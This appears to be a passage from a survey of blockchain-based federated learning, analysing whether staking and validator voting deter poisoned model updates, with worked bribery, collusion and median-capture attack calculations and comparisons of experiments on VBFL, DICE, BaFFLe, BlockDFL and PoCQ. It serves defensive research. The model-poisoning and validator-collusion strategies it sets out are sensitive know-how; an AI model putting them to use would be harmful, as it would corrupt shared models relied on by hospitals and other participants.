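In all these comparisons, the dishonest clients poisoned their updates but voted honestly, so the table gives no evidence about what happens when poisoners also vote for their own updates. Dong and colleagues left that case out because they believed they had proved that a rational attacker would never vote dishonestly.

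### Does a dishonest vote always lose money?

The proof calculates the average return on a false vote. Let $r$ be the dishonest share of a round's validators. Below one half, each liar loses its deposit $\gamma$, and above one half it gains $\gamma(1-r)/r$. Dong and colleagues integrate over all values of $r$:

$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.307\,\gamma$$

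Since the result is negative, they conclude that liars eventually lose all their tokens and that rational clients will therefore vote honestly.

The integral gives every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 the same weight, as if an attacker were as likely to control 90% of the validators as 10%. That conflicts with the paper's assumption that fewer than half of all clients are dishonest. In a real network, $r$ depends on how many clients the attacker controls and how many validators the system draws. If liars make up 40% of the validators, each loses its whole deposit, which is more than the theorem predicts, but at 60% each gains two thirds of a deposit.

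The average also assumes that the attacker lies regardless of its chances. Colluding validators know how many seats they hold, so they can lie when they have a majority and vote honestly otherwise. This strategy removes the first term from the integral and leaves a gain of $0.193\,\gamma$.

The same holds for a more realistic draw. Suppose that 40% of a large population is dishonest, that nine validators vote, and that the honest ones always judge correctly. With a deposit of 8 tokens, a member of the dishonest group loses an average of 2.7 tokens per vote if the group always lies, but gains 2.1 if it lies only when it holds at least five seats. Dong and colleagues discuss attackers who behave well while they wait for an opportunity, but count them as honest while they behave well.

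The best defence against dishonest validators is to draw so many validators that a minority never gets a majority of the seats. In the experiments, 45 of the 50 clients vote, so even 20 liars fill at most 44% of the seats. Dong and colleagues ran one test with dishonest validators, in which all the trainers were honest. The liars' average balance fell to zero within about 40 rounds. This was bound to happen if they lost every vote, because even at the smallest deposit tested, 2 tokens, a balance of 64 lasts for only 32 lost votes. The test confirms that the contract moves the tokens as designed, but it does not show how people with money at stake would behave.

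### Gains outside the system

The theorem also sets $B$ to zero. Dong and colleagues assume that attackers want both to damage the model and to keep their tokens, but they assign no value to the damage. A fraudster who wants a lender's model to approve bad loans may be willing to lose a deposit. For a validator with a 10% chance of success, an 8-token deposit and a possible reward of 6.4 tokens, the condition at the start of this section implies that lying is profitable if success is worth more than 65.6 tokens to it outside the system.

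Outside money may already have swung a vote of this kind. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, token holders of a separate service, UMA, vote on disputed outcomes. CoinDesk (2025) reported that a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April paid out as "yes", although there was no official agreement. The "yes" probability had risen from 9% to 100% within about a day. Many users suspected a large UMA holder of manipulation, and the Polymarket and UMA communities disagreed about what had happened. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) puts that holder's share of the voting power at about 25%.

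Schuh designed Accord, a service on the Solana blockchain in which randomly drawn jurors with deposits settle disputes. To guard against outside gains from dishonesty, he calculates what it would cost to bribe the jurors or to buy a majority of the stake, and advises applications to submit only disputes worth less than the lower figure. The value of a payment dispute is obvious, but the value of a corrupted classifier depends on who uses it and for what, so a federated network would have trouble setting such a ceiling. It could demand larger deposits to be safe, but these would keep out honest participants with little money.

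Lin and colleagues also put future income at risk. In DICE, their design, the contract locks a validator's deposit and each reward it earns until the validator has completed a set number of further checking tasks without being caught cheating. A validator with a long record therefore has more to lose than a new one. The customer may also stop ordering models if one turns out badly, which would end every validator's income. These measures raise the cost of cheating, but it is still profitable if the outside gain is large enough.

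A third remedy is to offset the outside gain with payments between participants. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals*, a 2025 paper on networks of physical devices, describes a scheme that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2021 for people who profit from a particular outcome of the vote. The payments compensate them for the money they would give up by reporting truthfully. A designer needs a rough estimate of the outside gain to set the payments.

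Raising the rewards for honest work can backfire if attackers can earn them too. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) cites an attack called ACE on systems that pay trainers for their measured contribution. The attackers craft updates that score well but teach the model nothing, reducing accuracy by 20% to 40% while earning two to three times the normal reward. Onobhayedo and Oamen propose paying only for updates that move the model in a direction it has not yet explored, but they have not built the system.

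### Bribes that the attacker never pays

An attacker who lacks votes can try to buy them. In the cheapest version, the attacker promises to pay people who vote the wrong way, but only if their side loses. Buterin (2015), a founder of Ethereum, describes this attack in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. In his example, each voter receives $P$ for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. (This $P$ is a payment, not the probability used above.) The attacker promises $P+\varepsilon$, slightly more than the normal reward, to everyone who votes for the false answer if the true answer wins.

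Suppose an attacker promises to pay people who vote for a falsehood, but only if the truth wins. Voters who expect the truth to win then earn slightly more by voting for the falsehood, and those who expect the falsehood to win should vote for it anyway. If everyone follows this reasoning, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker only has to convince voters that the attacker would pay, for example by locking the money in a smart contract.

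Deposits raise the amount an attacker must promise validators, but they do not remove the problem. Suppose again that nine validators, each with a deposit of 8 tokens, should reject a poisoned model. The attacker promises 13 tokens to any validator who votes to accept the model, payable only if the model is rejected. The table gives one validator's gain or loss.

| Votes of the other eight | It rejects | It accepts, no bribe | It accepts, with bribe |
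|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reject | 0 | −8 | +5 |
| 5 reject, 3 accept | +4 | −8 | +5 |
| 4 reject, 4 accept | +6.4 | +6.4 | +6.4 |
| 8 accept | −8 | 0 | 0 |

Given the bribe, a validator never does worse by voting to accept the poisoned model than by voting to reject it, and usually does better. At most four validators could claim the money, because it is paid only if the model is rejected and five votes would get it accepted. The attacker therefore needs 52 tokens in reserve, less than the 64 each client starts with in Dong and colleagues' experiments. With 45 validators, the promised bribe must exceed 15 tokens and up to 22 validators could claim it, so the attacker needs about 330 tokens, a tenth of all the tokens in the system.

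Buterin discusses several replies. Paul Sztorc proposes taking larger deposits from the losing side the closer the vote is, so that the attacker has to promise more than the full deposit. This does not stop an attacker with enough money, but such attackers may be rare. Another reply is for honest voters to vote for the falsehood just often enough to collect the bribe while the truth still wins. Buterin rejects this because a voter who gains by voting falsely some of the time gains more by doing it every time. He concedes that many systems with the same weakness survive in practice, perhaps because enough people behave honestly regardless of the money.

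In Accord, the first panel has three jurors, and the losing party can pay to appeal to new panels of 7, 15 and 31. Jurors on every panel are paid or penalised according to the final verdict. If the victim always appeals, the attacker must buy a majority of each panel, or 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 votes. In Schuh's example, a juror earns a fee of $5 and risks 200 units of collateral. If each unit is worth a dollar, 30 votes cost at least $6,150, which is more than the $2,000 the dispute is worth. The two votes needed on the first panel cost only $410. The protection therefore depends on the victim appealing, but Schuh notes that nothing forces the victim to do so and that the attacker can pay the victim not to.

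Appeals fit federated learning poorly. Schuh's example dispute takes about four days even without an appeal, so a dispute in each of 50 training rounds would take about 200 days in total. Appeals also require someone to notice the damage. A person whom a backdoor will harm next year has no reason to appeal today, although validators who believe they lost their deposits unfairly do.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, studied bribes for signing conflicting blocks. They looked for Nash equilibria, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. When the briber pays for every violation, whether or not the attack succeeds, honest behaviour is not an equilibrium. Slashing can make it one, but a second equilibrium remains in which everybody takes the bribe.

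They also found that this bad equilibrium costs the attacker less to bring about if the attack would make the token's price collapse. An honest validator who expects the collapse has little reason to protect a deposit that is about to lose its value. This weakens a common argument for staking, that people who hold a token will not attack the system its value depends on.

### Voting for the expected winner

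Even without a bribe, Dong and colleagues' rule pays validators for agreeing with the majority. Schuh derives the consequence for Accord, which has a similar rule. Suppose that a juror believes an option will win with probability $p$, earns $w$ if it does and loses $\lambda$ if it does not. The expected return from voting for that option is

$$p\,w - (1-p)\,\lambda$$

This rises with $p$, so the juror should vote for whichever option it expects to win.

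A validator may vote to accept a model even when it is sure the model is poisoned. Suppose its own data contain the images on which the model fails, but it thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will approve the model. If it gains 2 tokens for voting with the majority and loses its deposit of 8 tokens otherwise, a vote to reject returns −5 tokens on average and a vote to accept returns −1. The payment rule therefore discourages participants from reporting a backdoor that only a few of them can detect.

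The rule also penalises honest validators who judge less accurately than others, perhaps because their data are unusual. Suppose eight validators judge correctly 80% of the time and a ninth 60% of the time, with independent errors. With deposits of 8 tokens, the ninth loses an average of 1.8 tokens per vote and would use up 64 tokens in about 35 votes. The other eight share the tokens it loses.

Some validators may stop testing, because testing takes computing time and agreeing with the majority is enough to keep the deposit. In the loan run where the validators approved every model until about round 32, a participant could have approved them all untested until then and lost nothing. Blockchain researchers call this temptation the verifier's dilemma. Dong and colleagues avoid it by assuming unlimited computing capacity.

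The usual argument is that validators can agree on the truth most easily if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Experiments in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, a 2022 study of jurors who care only about their payments, support this when most jurors are well informed and the payments are set appropriately. Schuh adds that larger panels help if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If each juror is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a panel of three reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time and a panel of 31 almost always does. If each is right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is correct 35% of the time and a panel of 31 is correct 13% of the time.

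Validators often detect crude poisoning but may miss a well-hidden backdoor. Andreina and colleagues found that adaptive attackers misled up to half of the validators in BaFFLe. Validators' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because one model with a well-hidden backdoor can mislead all of them at once.

Designers can deal with validators who do not test by changing what they pay for. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery* also summarises a 2024 proposal by Zhao and colleagues for people who check proofs on a blockchain. It uses peer prediction, a family of methods that compare participants' reports and set payments so that honest effort is worthwhile. Those people all check the same proof. Honest reports from validators in federated learning will differ more, because they test one model on different data.

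### Honest trainers who lose their deposits

In Dong and colleagues' scheme, all trainers of a rejected model lose their deposits, including those who sent honest updates. The scheme depends on dishonest trainers losing their deposits more often than honest ones. Suppose 20 of the 50 clients are dishonest and validators reject a model whenever at least three of its five updates are poisoned. A dishonest trainer then loses its deposit in 51% of the rounds it is chosen for, and an honest one in 18%.

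The pool gives forfeited tokens to later trainers, so honest clients gain tokens as a group. In the experiments, the honest trainers' average balance rose while most dishonest trainers ran out of tokens. But Dong and colleagues found that unlucky honest trainers could still drop out, and could do so sooner when the deposit was large and there were many attackers. They used a deposit of 32 tokens for the X-rays, so a client with 64 tokens could not pay the deposit again after two losses without a reward in between. Smaller deposits kept more honest clients in the system but removed the attackers more slowly.

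An attacker can exploit these shared penalties. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes blockchain participants who accept losses to reduce others' income and make them leave. Once enough have left, the attacker may earn more or find it easier to seize a majority. Under Dong and colleagues' rules, a trainer can send an update so damaging that the validators are sure to reject the round. The attacker loses 8 tokens, and the other four trainers lose 32 in total. An attacker with 64 tokens could do this eight times and cost honest trainers up to 256 tokens. Later trainers would recover those tokens from the pool, but clients who had run out by then could not return.

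A network could let trainers dispute a rejection. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking the output of language models that other people's computers run, includes such a rule. A worker whose output the verifiers reject pays a fee $c$ to dispute the decision and receives $2c$ if the dispute succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the expected gain is

$$2cp - c = c\,(2p-1)$$

A worker gains $c$ from a successful dispute and loses $c$ from a failed one, so disputing is worthwhile only if the probability of success, $p$, exceeds one half. A worker with a 90% chance of success gains $0.8c$ on average, while one with a 20% chance loses $0.6c$. Disputing is therefore worthwhile for honest workers, who are more likely to succeed, but not for dishonest ones.

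The rule works if honest work usually passes the check and dishonest work usually fails. *VeriLLM* derives a condition for this. If an honest result is too far from the correct one with probability $\mu$, the honest share of the verifiers must exceed

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\mu)^2}$$

The required share of honest verifiers is 55% for an error rate of 5% and 62% for 10%. At an error rate of about 29%, every verifier would have to be honest.

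Staking is harder to use against dishonesty in federated learning because validators have trouble telling dishonest updates from honest ones. Two computers that run the same language model on the same question should give nearly the same answer, but honest trainers with different data send different updates. PoCQ, by Abed and colleagues, accepted almost all honest updates but also every update from the LIE attack on non-IID data. A LIE attacker whose update was rejected could therefore expect to win a dispute over it.

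If validators test each update separately, an honest trainer loses its deposit only if they misjudge its own update, so no dispute process is needed to avoid collective punishment. This requires more tests and exposes the updates to the validators.

### Who enforces the penalty?

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) argue in *Too Late to Slash* that blockchains fail to enforce slashing in the cases that matter most. A slashing penalty is a transaction that takes effect only when validators include it in a block, so a large enough group of dishonest validators can leave out the transactions that would punish them.

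Chung and Liu-Zhang show how such a group can form without its members first risking their deposits. This answers the usual objection that no group can form because anyone who starts an attack to see who follows will lose its deposit. Validators register their willingness to attack in a smart contract, which is not an offence. If too few have registered by the deadline, the attack doesn't go ahead and nobody loses anything. If enough have, they sign two conflicting versions of the ledger, block all penalties and withdraw their deposits. Following this plan is a Nash equilibrium for any positive gain, however small compared with the deposits.

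The result is theoretical. The group needs more power than it would take just to split the ledger, and Chung and Liu-Zhang leave out the possible fall in the token's price. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) offer a partial reply with a blockchain protocol that can punish attackers without harming honest participants, as long as the attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake. The protocol requires honest participants to stay active and messages to arrive within a known time, possibly days or weeks. If delays have no limit, no protocol can guarantee such punishment against attackers with a third of the stake or more, because they can sell their holdings before anyone learns of the attack.

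Dong and colleagues assume that the underlying blockchain is secure, but colluders could also use registration to attack the validators' vote, and they would need only a majority of one round's validators. A contract could count the validators willing to collude and call for a false vote only if they held more than half of the seats. Otherwise they would vote honestly and keep their deposits. If the colluders held at least one seat more than they needed for a majority, a member who voted honestly would be outvoted and lose its deposit, while the rest would share the deposits of the honest validators.

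Even the guarantee by Budish and colleagues relies on evidence that a vote on a classifier does not normally leave behind. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks proves its own guilt, but one that approves a poisoned model may have been fooled. *SettleFL* can penalise faults in reward payments because anyone can work out the correct sum from a published list, but it does not cover the judging of updates or collusion.

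Chung and Liu-Zhang exempt penalties from outside the protocol, such as a court judgment, because the attackers do not control them. Hospitals that train a model together can write such penalties into a contract, but participants in an open network may not know whom to sue.

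## What happens in experiments when validators lie?

Most tests of peer validation include participants who send poisoned updates but vote honestly. Only a few include false votes, and in some of those the defence could hardly have failed. A false vote does harm only if it changes a verdict, so a demanding test needs enough lying validators to decide some of the votes, and poisoned updates for them to approve. Dong and colleagues' one run with dishonest validators had only honest trainers, so there was no poisoned update to approve.

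### Too few liars to change a verdict

Chen and colleagues tested false votes in VBFL with 20 devices, three of them dishonest. In each round, 12 devices trained, five validated and three acted as miners. Dishonest devices added noise to their updates when training, ran the normal accuracy test but cast the opposite vote when validating, and behaved honestly when mining. The accuracy curve almost overlapped with the curve from runs in which the same three devices voted honestly, and they conclude that a few dishonest validators do not disrupt validation. They report only the curves for this test, with no accuracy figure.

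The random assignment of roles made the test easy to pass. Three of the five validators must vote for an update to get it accepted. All three liars become validators in the same round with probability

$$\frac{\binom{17}{2}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{136}{15{,}504} \approx 0.9\%$$

| Liars among the five validators | Share of rounds | Dishonest devices left to train | Honest validators who must misjudge a poisoned update for it to pass |
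|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | up to 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 46.1% | up to 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 13.2% | up to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9% | none | no poisoned update to pass |

When lying validators have a majority, they have no poisoned update to protect. They can still reject all 12 honest updates, but this should happen in about one round out of 100, and one wasted round would barely show on the curve.

In all other rounds, a poisoned update passes only if honest validators make mistakes. The set-up made mistakes less likely, because every device tested on the same 10,000 digits and the attackers used crude noise. If eight devices had been dishonest instead of three, they would have held at least three of the five validator seats in 30% of rounds, usually with about four poisoned updates to approve.

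Lin and colleagues tested DICE with many more validators. They used 1,173 validators and 100 trainers for three image-classification tasks, and 678 validators and 50 trainers for six tasks on biomedical text. In both cases, 20% of the trainers and 20% of the validators were dishonest. Each dishonest participant chose at random in every round between poisoning and free-riding:

- A poisoning trainer trained on mislabelled examples, and a poisoning validator gave random passing scores to the dishonest trainers' updates.
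- A free-riding trainer resubmitted an honest trainer's old update. A free-riding validator copied another validator's hashes and later its results.

Copying another validator's hash should fail, because each validator must include its own blockchain address in the hash of its result. A copied hash contains the wrong address, which the smart contract detects when the validators reveal their results.

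The trained models performed almost as well as in an ideal run with only honest and well-equipped participants. DICE protected the rewards as well as Refiner did, an earlier design in which every validator checks every update. Lin and colleagues had switched off slashing, the rule that burns the deposits of validators caught cheating, to keep each side's share of the stake fixed, so the voting rules worked without that threat.

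The dishonest validators, who made up 20% of the total, had almost no chance of winning a vote. A result needed at least 421 votes from a committee with an expected size of 891. With 20% of the stake, the dishonest validators could expect about 178 votes, with a standard deviation of about 13, so they would have needed to exceed their expected number by 18 standard deviations. The experiment supports the claim that the software follows the rules, but it provides little evidence about the case that matters for the security proof, in which dishonest validators hold nearly a third of the stake. Lin and colleagues also relaxed the target for the risk of a wrong result from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, which reduced the number of validators they had to run.

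Andreina and colleagues' experiments with BaFFLe included no lying validators. A single client sent poisoned updates, and all the errors in the vote were honest mistakes. Their estimate that ten validators can include up to three liars is therefore untested.

Counting votes by hand gives an idea of how lying validators would have changed the results. With five votes needed to reject a model, four liars would have changed nothing on FEMNIST, where all ten validators recognised the attack. A poisoned model would still have received six votes against it, and a clean model only four. In the CIFAR-10 cases where exactly five validators recognised an attack that adapted to the defence, replacing one of them with a liar would have let the poisoned model through.

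### Liars who do not coordinate

The effect of lying validators depends on whether they vote for the same result, as well as on how many there are. In DICE, a committee member votes for a particular result, identified partly by its hash. Honest validators run the same calculation on the same data, so they all vote for the same result. The dishonest validators in the experiment assigned random scores. Unless they had agreed on the random numbers beforehand, which Lin and colleagues do not describe, their results differed and their votes were split among many candidates.

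Liars who split their votes in this way could not get a false result adopted even with a majority. If they held 60% of the stake, the honest side would expect about 356 of the 891 votes, also short of the 421 needed, so the committee would probably adopt nothing. Real colluders could avoid this by agreeing on one false score in advance. With 60% of the stake, they would expect about 535 votes for it, enough for the committee to adopt it.

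Qin and colleagues went further in their tests of BlockDFL and had dishonest participants attack in every role. They simulated 50 participants and varied the dishonest share from 0% to 60%. Dishonest trainers labelled some of their 1s as 7s in MNIST, and some cats as dogs and deer as horses in CIFAR-10. Dishonest aggregators averaged the five updates that scored worst in the accuracy test. Qin and colleagues chose not to have them pick updates from the trainers with the least stake, because others could easily have noticed that. Dishonest validators voted the opposite way to honest ones.

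Always voting the opposite way from an honest validator is a poor attack strategy. In BlockDFL, an honest validator approves only candidates with one of the best two Krum scores out of eight, so a validator that literally did the opposite would approve the other six. When 40% of the participants are dishonest, only about three of the eight candidates come from dishonest aggregators, so roughly half of those six may come from honest ones. Even a committee made up entirely of dishonest validators could therefore adopt a harmless model. Colluders who approved only their own candidates would do more damage.

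### How 40% dishonest participants fit a limit of one third

Qin and colleagues ran BlockDFL five times at each share of dishonest participants, for 200 rounds on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10, and averaged the accuracy over the last fifth of the rounds. With no dishonest participants and IID data, BlockDFL reached 99.29% on MNIST and 87.41% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.28% and 87.84% for plain averaging. BlockDFL's accuracy stayed fairly steady up to a dishonest share of 40%, on both IID and non-IID data ($\alpha = 1.0$), while that of plain averaging fell sharply. Biscotti, an earlier design without a server, withstood a dishonest share of 30% on MNIST but less than 20% on CIFAR-10.

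Accuracy is a lenient measure here, because mislabelling one of the ten digits can lower it by only about ten points. The researchers also used a stricter measure, the share of adopted models that contained at least one poisoned update. In the last fifth of the rounds, this share was almost zero with up to 40% dishonest participants, except on non-IID CIFAR-10, where it was slightly higher.

This result is consistent with the voting rule's safety limit of one third, because a committee split between honest members and liars usually adopts nothing, and honest participants gain stake faster. A large dishonest minority therefore mainly causes delays. Qin and colleagues found that empty blocks became more common as the dishonest share rose.

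Measuring accuracy in the last fifth of the rounds favours BlockDFL, because by then the liars have lost much of their influence. Qin and colleagues observe that BlockDFL becomes immune gradually, and sooner with fewer dishonest participants. Early damage may matter little if honest training later repairs it, but a customer who took the model after 20 rounds would get less protection than the results suggest.

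The limit of one third also guards against validators who tell different peers different things, which these experiments do not test. The validators that Qin and colleagues describe cast false votes but do not send contradictory ones.

If liars are consistent, the side that more often fills five of the seven seats wins in the long run. With 40% dishonest participants and equal stakes, the odds favour the honest side by about five to one. With 60%, the odds are exactly reversed, and the dishonest side would collect the stake. BlockDFL's limit in these simulations is therefore probably close to one half, though Qin and colleagues do not claim that it resists attacks above 40%.

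### Attackers whose updates serve as evidence

Validators can also reach a wrong verdict without lying. A PoCQ validator has no test images, so it compares an update with its own and with those of the other trainers assigned to it. If most of these updates are poisoned, a validator that follows every rule still rejects honest ones.

To test how many attackers this method can withstand, Abed and colleagues raised the number of dishonest participants from 4 of 20 to 6, 8, 10 and 11, and repeated the test with two committee sizes. The attackers either reversed the signs of their updates or added independent Gaussian noise. Abed and colleagues tested false voting separately, and do not report that these attackers also cast false votes.

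Under sign flipping, PoCQ's accuracy fell from 77.6% with eight attackers to 13.2% with ten, close to the 11% expected from guessing among the nine tissue classes. The share of honest updates it excluded rose from 11% to 96%. With the same increase in attackers, accuracy collapsed to 18.6% for VBFL and 4.7% for LBFL.

Noise did far less harm. PoCQ rejected almost every noisy update and fewer than one honest update in a hundred, even when 11 of the 20 participants were attackers. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.1%, perhaps because excluding 11 participants left the images of only nine to train on.

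### Why coordinated attackers capture a median

PoCQ's direction test compares an update with the median of the reference updates, parameter by parameter. Suppose a reference contains three honest updates and four poisoned ones, and the honest updates slightly increase a parameter.

| Attack | Honest values | Poisoned values | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | +0.01, +0.02, +0.03 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 | −0.01 |
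| Noise | +0.01, +0.02, +0.03 | −0.09, −0.04, +0.11, +0.15 | +0.02 |

The attackers have the same majority in both cases. The flipped values all lie on one side of zero, so the middle value is one of theirs. The noisy values fall on both sides and leave the honest values in the middle. If the middle value is a flipped one for most parameters, the median of a reference with mostly flipped updates points backwards, so honest updates point against it and fail the test.

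The sign-flipping attackers do not have to communicate. They all learned the same task, so their updates are similar, and so are the reversed versions. Abed and colleagues point out that independent noise has no shared direction, so attackers who send it cannot shift the median together.

Noisy updates do resemble each other in length, because random noise over many parameters has almost the same total length every time. If most of a reference is noisy, the median length is too high and a noisy update looks normal. PoCQ probably recovers because its limits are uneven. It flags a layer more than 2.5 times as long as the median but tolerates one as short as a tenth of it. Honest updates therefore pass even when most of the reference is noisy, and noisy updates fail whenever most of the reference is honest.

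Rejections then add up. A participant's reputation starts at 0.5, stays fixed for the first five rounds, and is then updated by the rule

$$R' = 0.9\,R \pm 0.1$$

with a plus for an accepted update and a minus for a rejected one. Three rejections in a row take it from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and 0.094. Below 0.1, the participant is suspended for at least five rounds. Each suspended attacker leaves a larger honest share in everybody's references. Abed and colleagues report that noisy attackers rarely form the majority of a reference, even when they are the majority of the network.

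With sign flipping, the same process can work against honest participants. Once flipped updates dominate enough references, PoCQ rejects and then suspends honest participants, so the remaining references contain even more flipped updates. This feedback explains why the system fails abruptly between eight and ten attackers.

A rough calculation shows how close the two cases are at the start. Suppose that five validators with equal votes judge each update. Each validator compares it with its own update and four others, and rejects an honest update whenever most of these five updates are flipped. If the errors are independent, the committee wrongly rejects an honest update 21% of the time with eight attackers and 60% of the time with ten. The measured rate with eight attackers was 11%, presumably lower because the attackers lost reputation during the run.

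With exactly ten attackers, a flipped update has the same 60% chance of rejection as an honest one, and validators can't tell from the updates which half of the participants is honest. Which side prevails may depend on luck in the early rounds. Abed and colleagues put the limit on attackers at fewer than half of the participants.

Dishonest votes would lower the limit of one half. If the eight attackers in this calculation also voted against every honest update, the chance of wrongly rejecting one would rise from 21% to 57%. PoCQ has a separate check for such votes, so the limit depends on that check working.

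### Why larger committees do not help

Larger committees did not prevent the collapse, because on average they contain the same share of attackers as small ones. A larger committee is more likely to have the same majority as the population it is drawn from, so it helps when less than half of the population is dishonest and hurts when more than half is. If 40% of a large population is dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 32% of the time, and a committee of 21 has one 17% of the time. If 60% is dishonest, the chance rises from 68% for five to 83% for 21.

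The median does not explain why VBFL and LBFL failed at the same point, because their validators measure accuracy on their own images, which attackers cannot change. With four sign-flipping attackers and non-IID data, VBFL excluded 69% of the flipped updates and 8% of the honest ones. At those rates, ten attackers would get about three updates into the average, alongside about nine honest ones, and the shared model would still improve at about half its normal speed. VBFL's test must therefore have become less accurate as the number of attackers grew. This may be because every poisoned update that passes damages the shared model, and validators start from that model when they train their own for comparison.

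### A reference from outside the group

To withstand a dishonest majority, validators need a standard that the participants cannot outvote. Abed and colleagues give the example of FLTrust, in which the server holds a small, clean "root dataset" and trains on it to produce a reference update. The server then weights each participant's update by its similarity to this reference.

If an honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the server's reference, the same update with its signs flipped has a similarity of −0.3, whether two participants or 18 have flipped theirs. The number of attackers no longer affects how the server judges each update, so the limit of one half does not apply. More attackers still reduce how much the model can learn, because the server is left with only the honest participants' data.

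Two results described earlier support this reasoning. FedVal, which relies on a trusted server's examples, withstood 80% malicious participants. Sentinel, in which each participant relies on its own data, also withstood 80% when the attackers added random noise and the data were IID.

Updates from the LIE attack were closer to the group's shared direction than honest updates were. If the server's outside reference points in roughly that direction, FLTrust may give attackers who use LIE more weight than honest participants.

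The main drawback is that participants must trust whoever chooses the root dataset, since that choice determines what counts as a good update. A corrupt server could mislabel the data and bias every score. Even an honest server might leave out a rare disease, and updates from the one hospital that treats it would then look wrong.

T-BFL, another design that Abed and colleagues describe, removes the server by giving every participant the same public dataset, so everyone can test every update and recompute everyone else's scores. The participants must still trust whoever collected and labelled the data, and an attacker can use its own copy to adjust an update until it passes. Abed and colleagues consider such a dataset unrealistic for hospitals, which cannot release the records it would need, and accept the limit of one half instead.

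### The experiments compared

| System | Data | Dishonest share | Type of lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBFL | MNIST, IID | 3 of 20 devices | Noisy updates; validators reverse their votes | Accuracy almost the same as with honest votes |
| DICE | Three image tasks and six text tasks, non-IID | 20% of trainers and 20% of validators | Mislabelled data or copied updates; invented scores or copied results | Accuracy near the ideal; rewards protected |
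| BaFFLe | CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, non-IID | One trainer | Poisoned updates; no false votes | Tolerance of about three liars in ten calculated, not tested |
| BlockDFL | MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID | 0% to 60% of 50 participants | Mislabelled data; aggregators pick the worst updates; validators vote the opposite way | Accuracy fairly steady up to 40% |
| PoCQ | PathMNIST | 8 of 20 | Sign-flipped updates, which also serve as evidence | 77.6% accuracy |
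| PoCQ | PathMNIST | 10 of 20 | Sign-flipped updates, which also serve as evidence | 13.2% accuracy |
| PoCQ | PathMNIST | 11 of 20 | Independent noise | 73.1% accuracy |
| VBFL, rerun by PoCQ's designers | PathMNIST | 10 of 20 | Sign-flipped updates | 18.6% accuracy |
| LBFL, rerun by PoCQ's designers | PathMNIST | 10 of 20 | Sign-flipped updates | 4.7% accuracy |

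## Can a dishonest vote be proved dishonest?

Outvoting liars works only while honest validators are in the majority. The alternative is to make each vote checkable, so that one honest participant can expose a false vote no matter how many liars support it. Votes are hard to check when validators test updates on their own images, as in VBFL. If a validator reports that an update lowered accuracy by 12 points, nobody else can repeat the test without those images, so they can't tell a liar from an honest validator with unusual data.

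PoCQ's validators compare updates with one another instead, so anyone who holds the same updates can repeat the calculation. Abed and colleagues use this to punish false votes without relying on a majority.

### From commitment to vote

A round of PoCQ has five steps that matter here:

1. The hash of the previous block fixes a public list of each trainer's validators.
2. Each trainer signs and publishes a hash of its update, together with the update's length in each of the network's four layers.
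3. Once the block with these commitments closes, each trainer sends the update itself to its validators. They check that it matches the published hash and lengths.
4. Each validator runs the length and direction tests and publishes a signed vote with the numbers behind it: four length ratios and one cosine similarity.
5. The participants check the votes, remove anyone whom the record proves dishonest, discard that participant's votes and count the rest.

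PoCQ removes a participant permanently on any of five grounds:

- Its update does not match its published hash.
- Its update does not match its published layer lengths.
- It publishes a hash that it has already used.
- It publishes a hash that another participant published first.
- Its vote contradicts the evidence.

An abnormal update only lowers the trainer's reputation, because it doesn't prove dishonesty. Suspensions for low reputation double in length each time, from 5 rounds to 10, 20 and 40. Abed and colleagues reserve permanent removal for proven violations because a network that removes an honest hospital by mistake loses that hospital's data for good.

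### Which false votes can others detect?

A lying validator must publish numbers along with its vote. Whether anyone can catch it depends on which number it falsifies.

| What the liar publishes | Who can expose it |
|---|---|
| True numbers and a vote that contradicts them | Anyone who reads the vote |
| False length ratios | Anyone, from the published layer lengths |
| A false cosine that makes a good update fail | The rejected trainer, through a challenge |
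| A false cosine that makes a poisoned update pass | Nobody, under the published rules |

Length ratios are easy to check. Suppose a validator claims that the first layer of an update is 3.1 times as long as the median of its reference updates. The assignment list shows which updates the validator held, and the ledger contains their layer lengths. If the trainer's layer length is 1.0 and the median is 1.1, the true ratio is 0.91, and the validator's signature proves that it made the false claim.

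Only the assigned validators receive the full updates needed to calculate the cosine, so a trainer whose update fails can challenge a vote against it. The validator must then disclose its own update and the others it used as a reference. Their hashes are already on the ledger, so it cannot swap them for different ones. Any participant can recalculate the cosine, and the network removes the validator if the published value was false. If the value was correct, the trainer loses reputation, which discourages frivolous challenges.

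Settling a dispute about one update thus exposes several other trainers' updates to the whole network. The rule for a validator that does not respond is also unclear. Abed and colleagues write that silence "constitutes failure of the challenge", and elsewhere that a trainer whose challenge fails loses reputation. Read literally, these rules would let a dishonest validator escape by staying silent, while the trainer it wronged lost reputation. Abed and colleagues probably mean that the silent validator loses, but an implementation would have to specify this.

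### Liars and copiers in simulation

Abed and colleagues tested these rules on non-IID PathMNIST data with 20 participants. Without an attack, PoCQ's accuracy was 77.59%. The bad-mouthing validators voted against every update they received, regardless of the test results.

| Dishonest participants | Dishonest participants removed or suspended | Honest participants lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
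| 3 bad-mouthing validators | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 bad-mouthing validators | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
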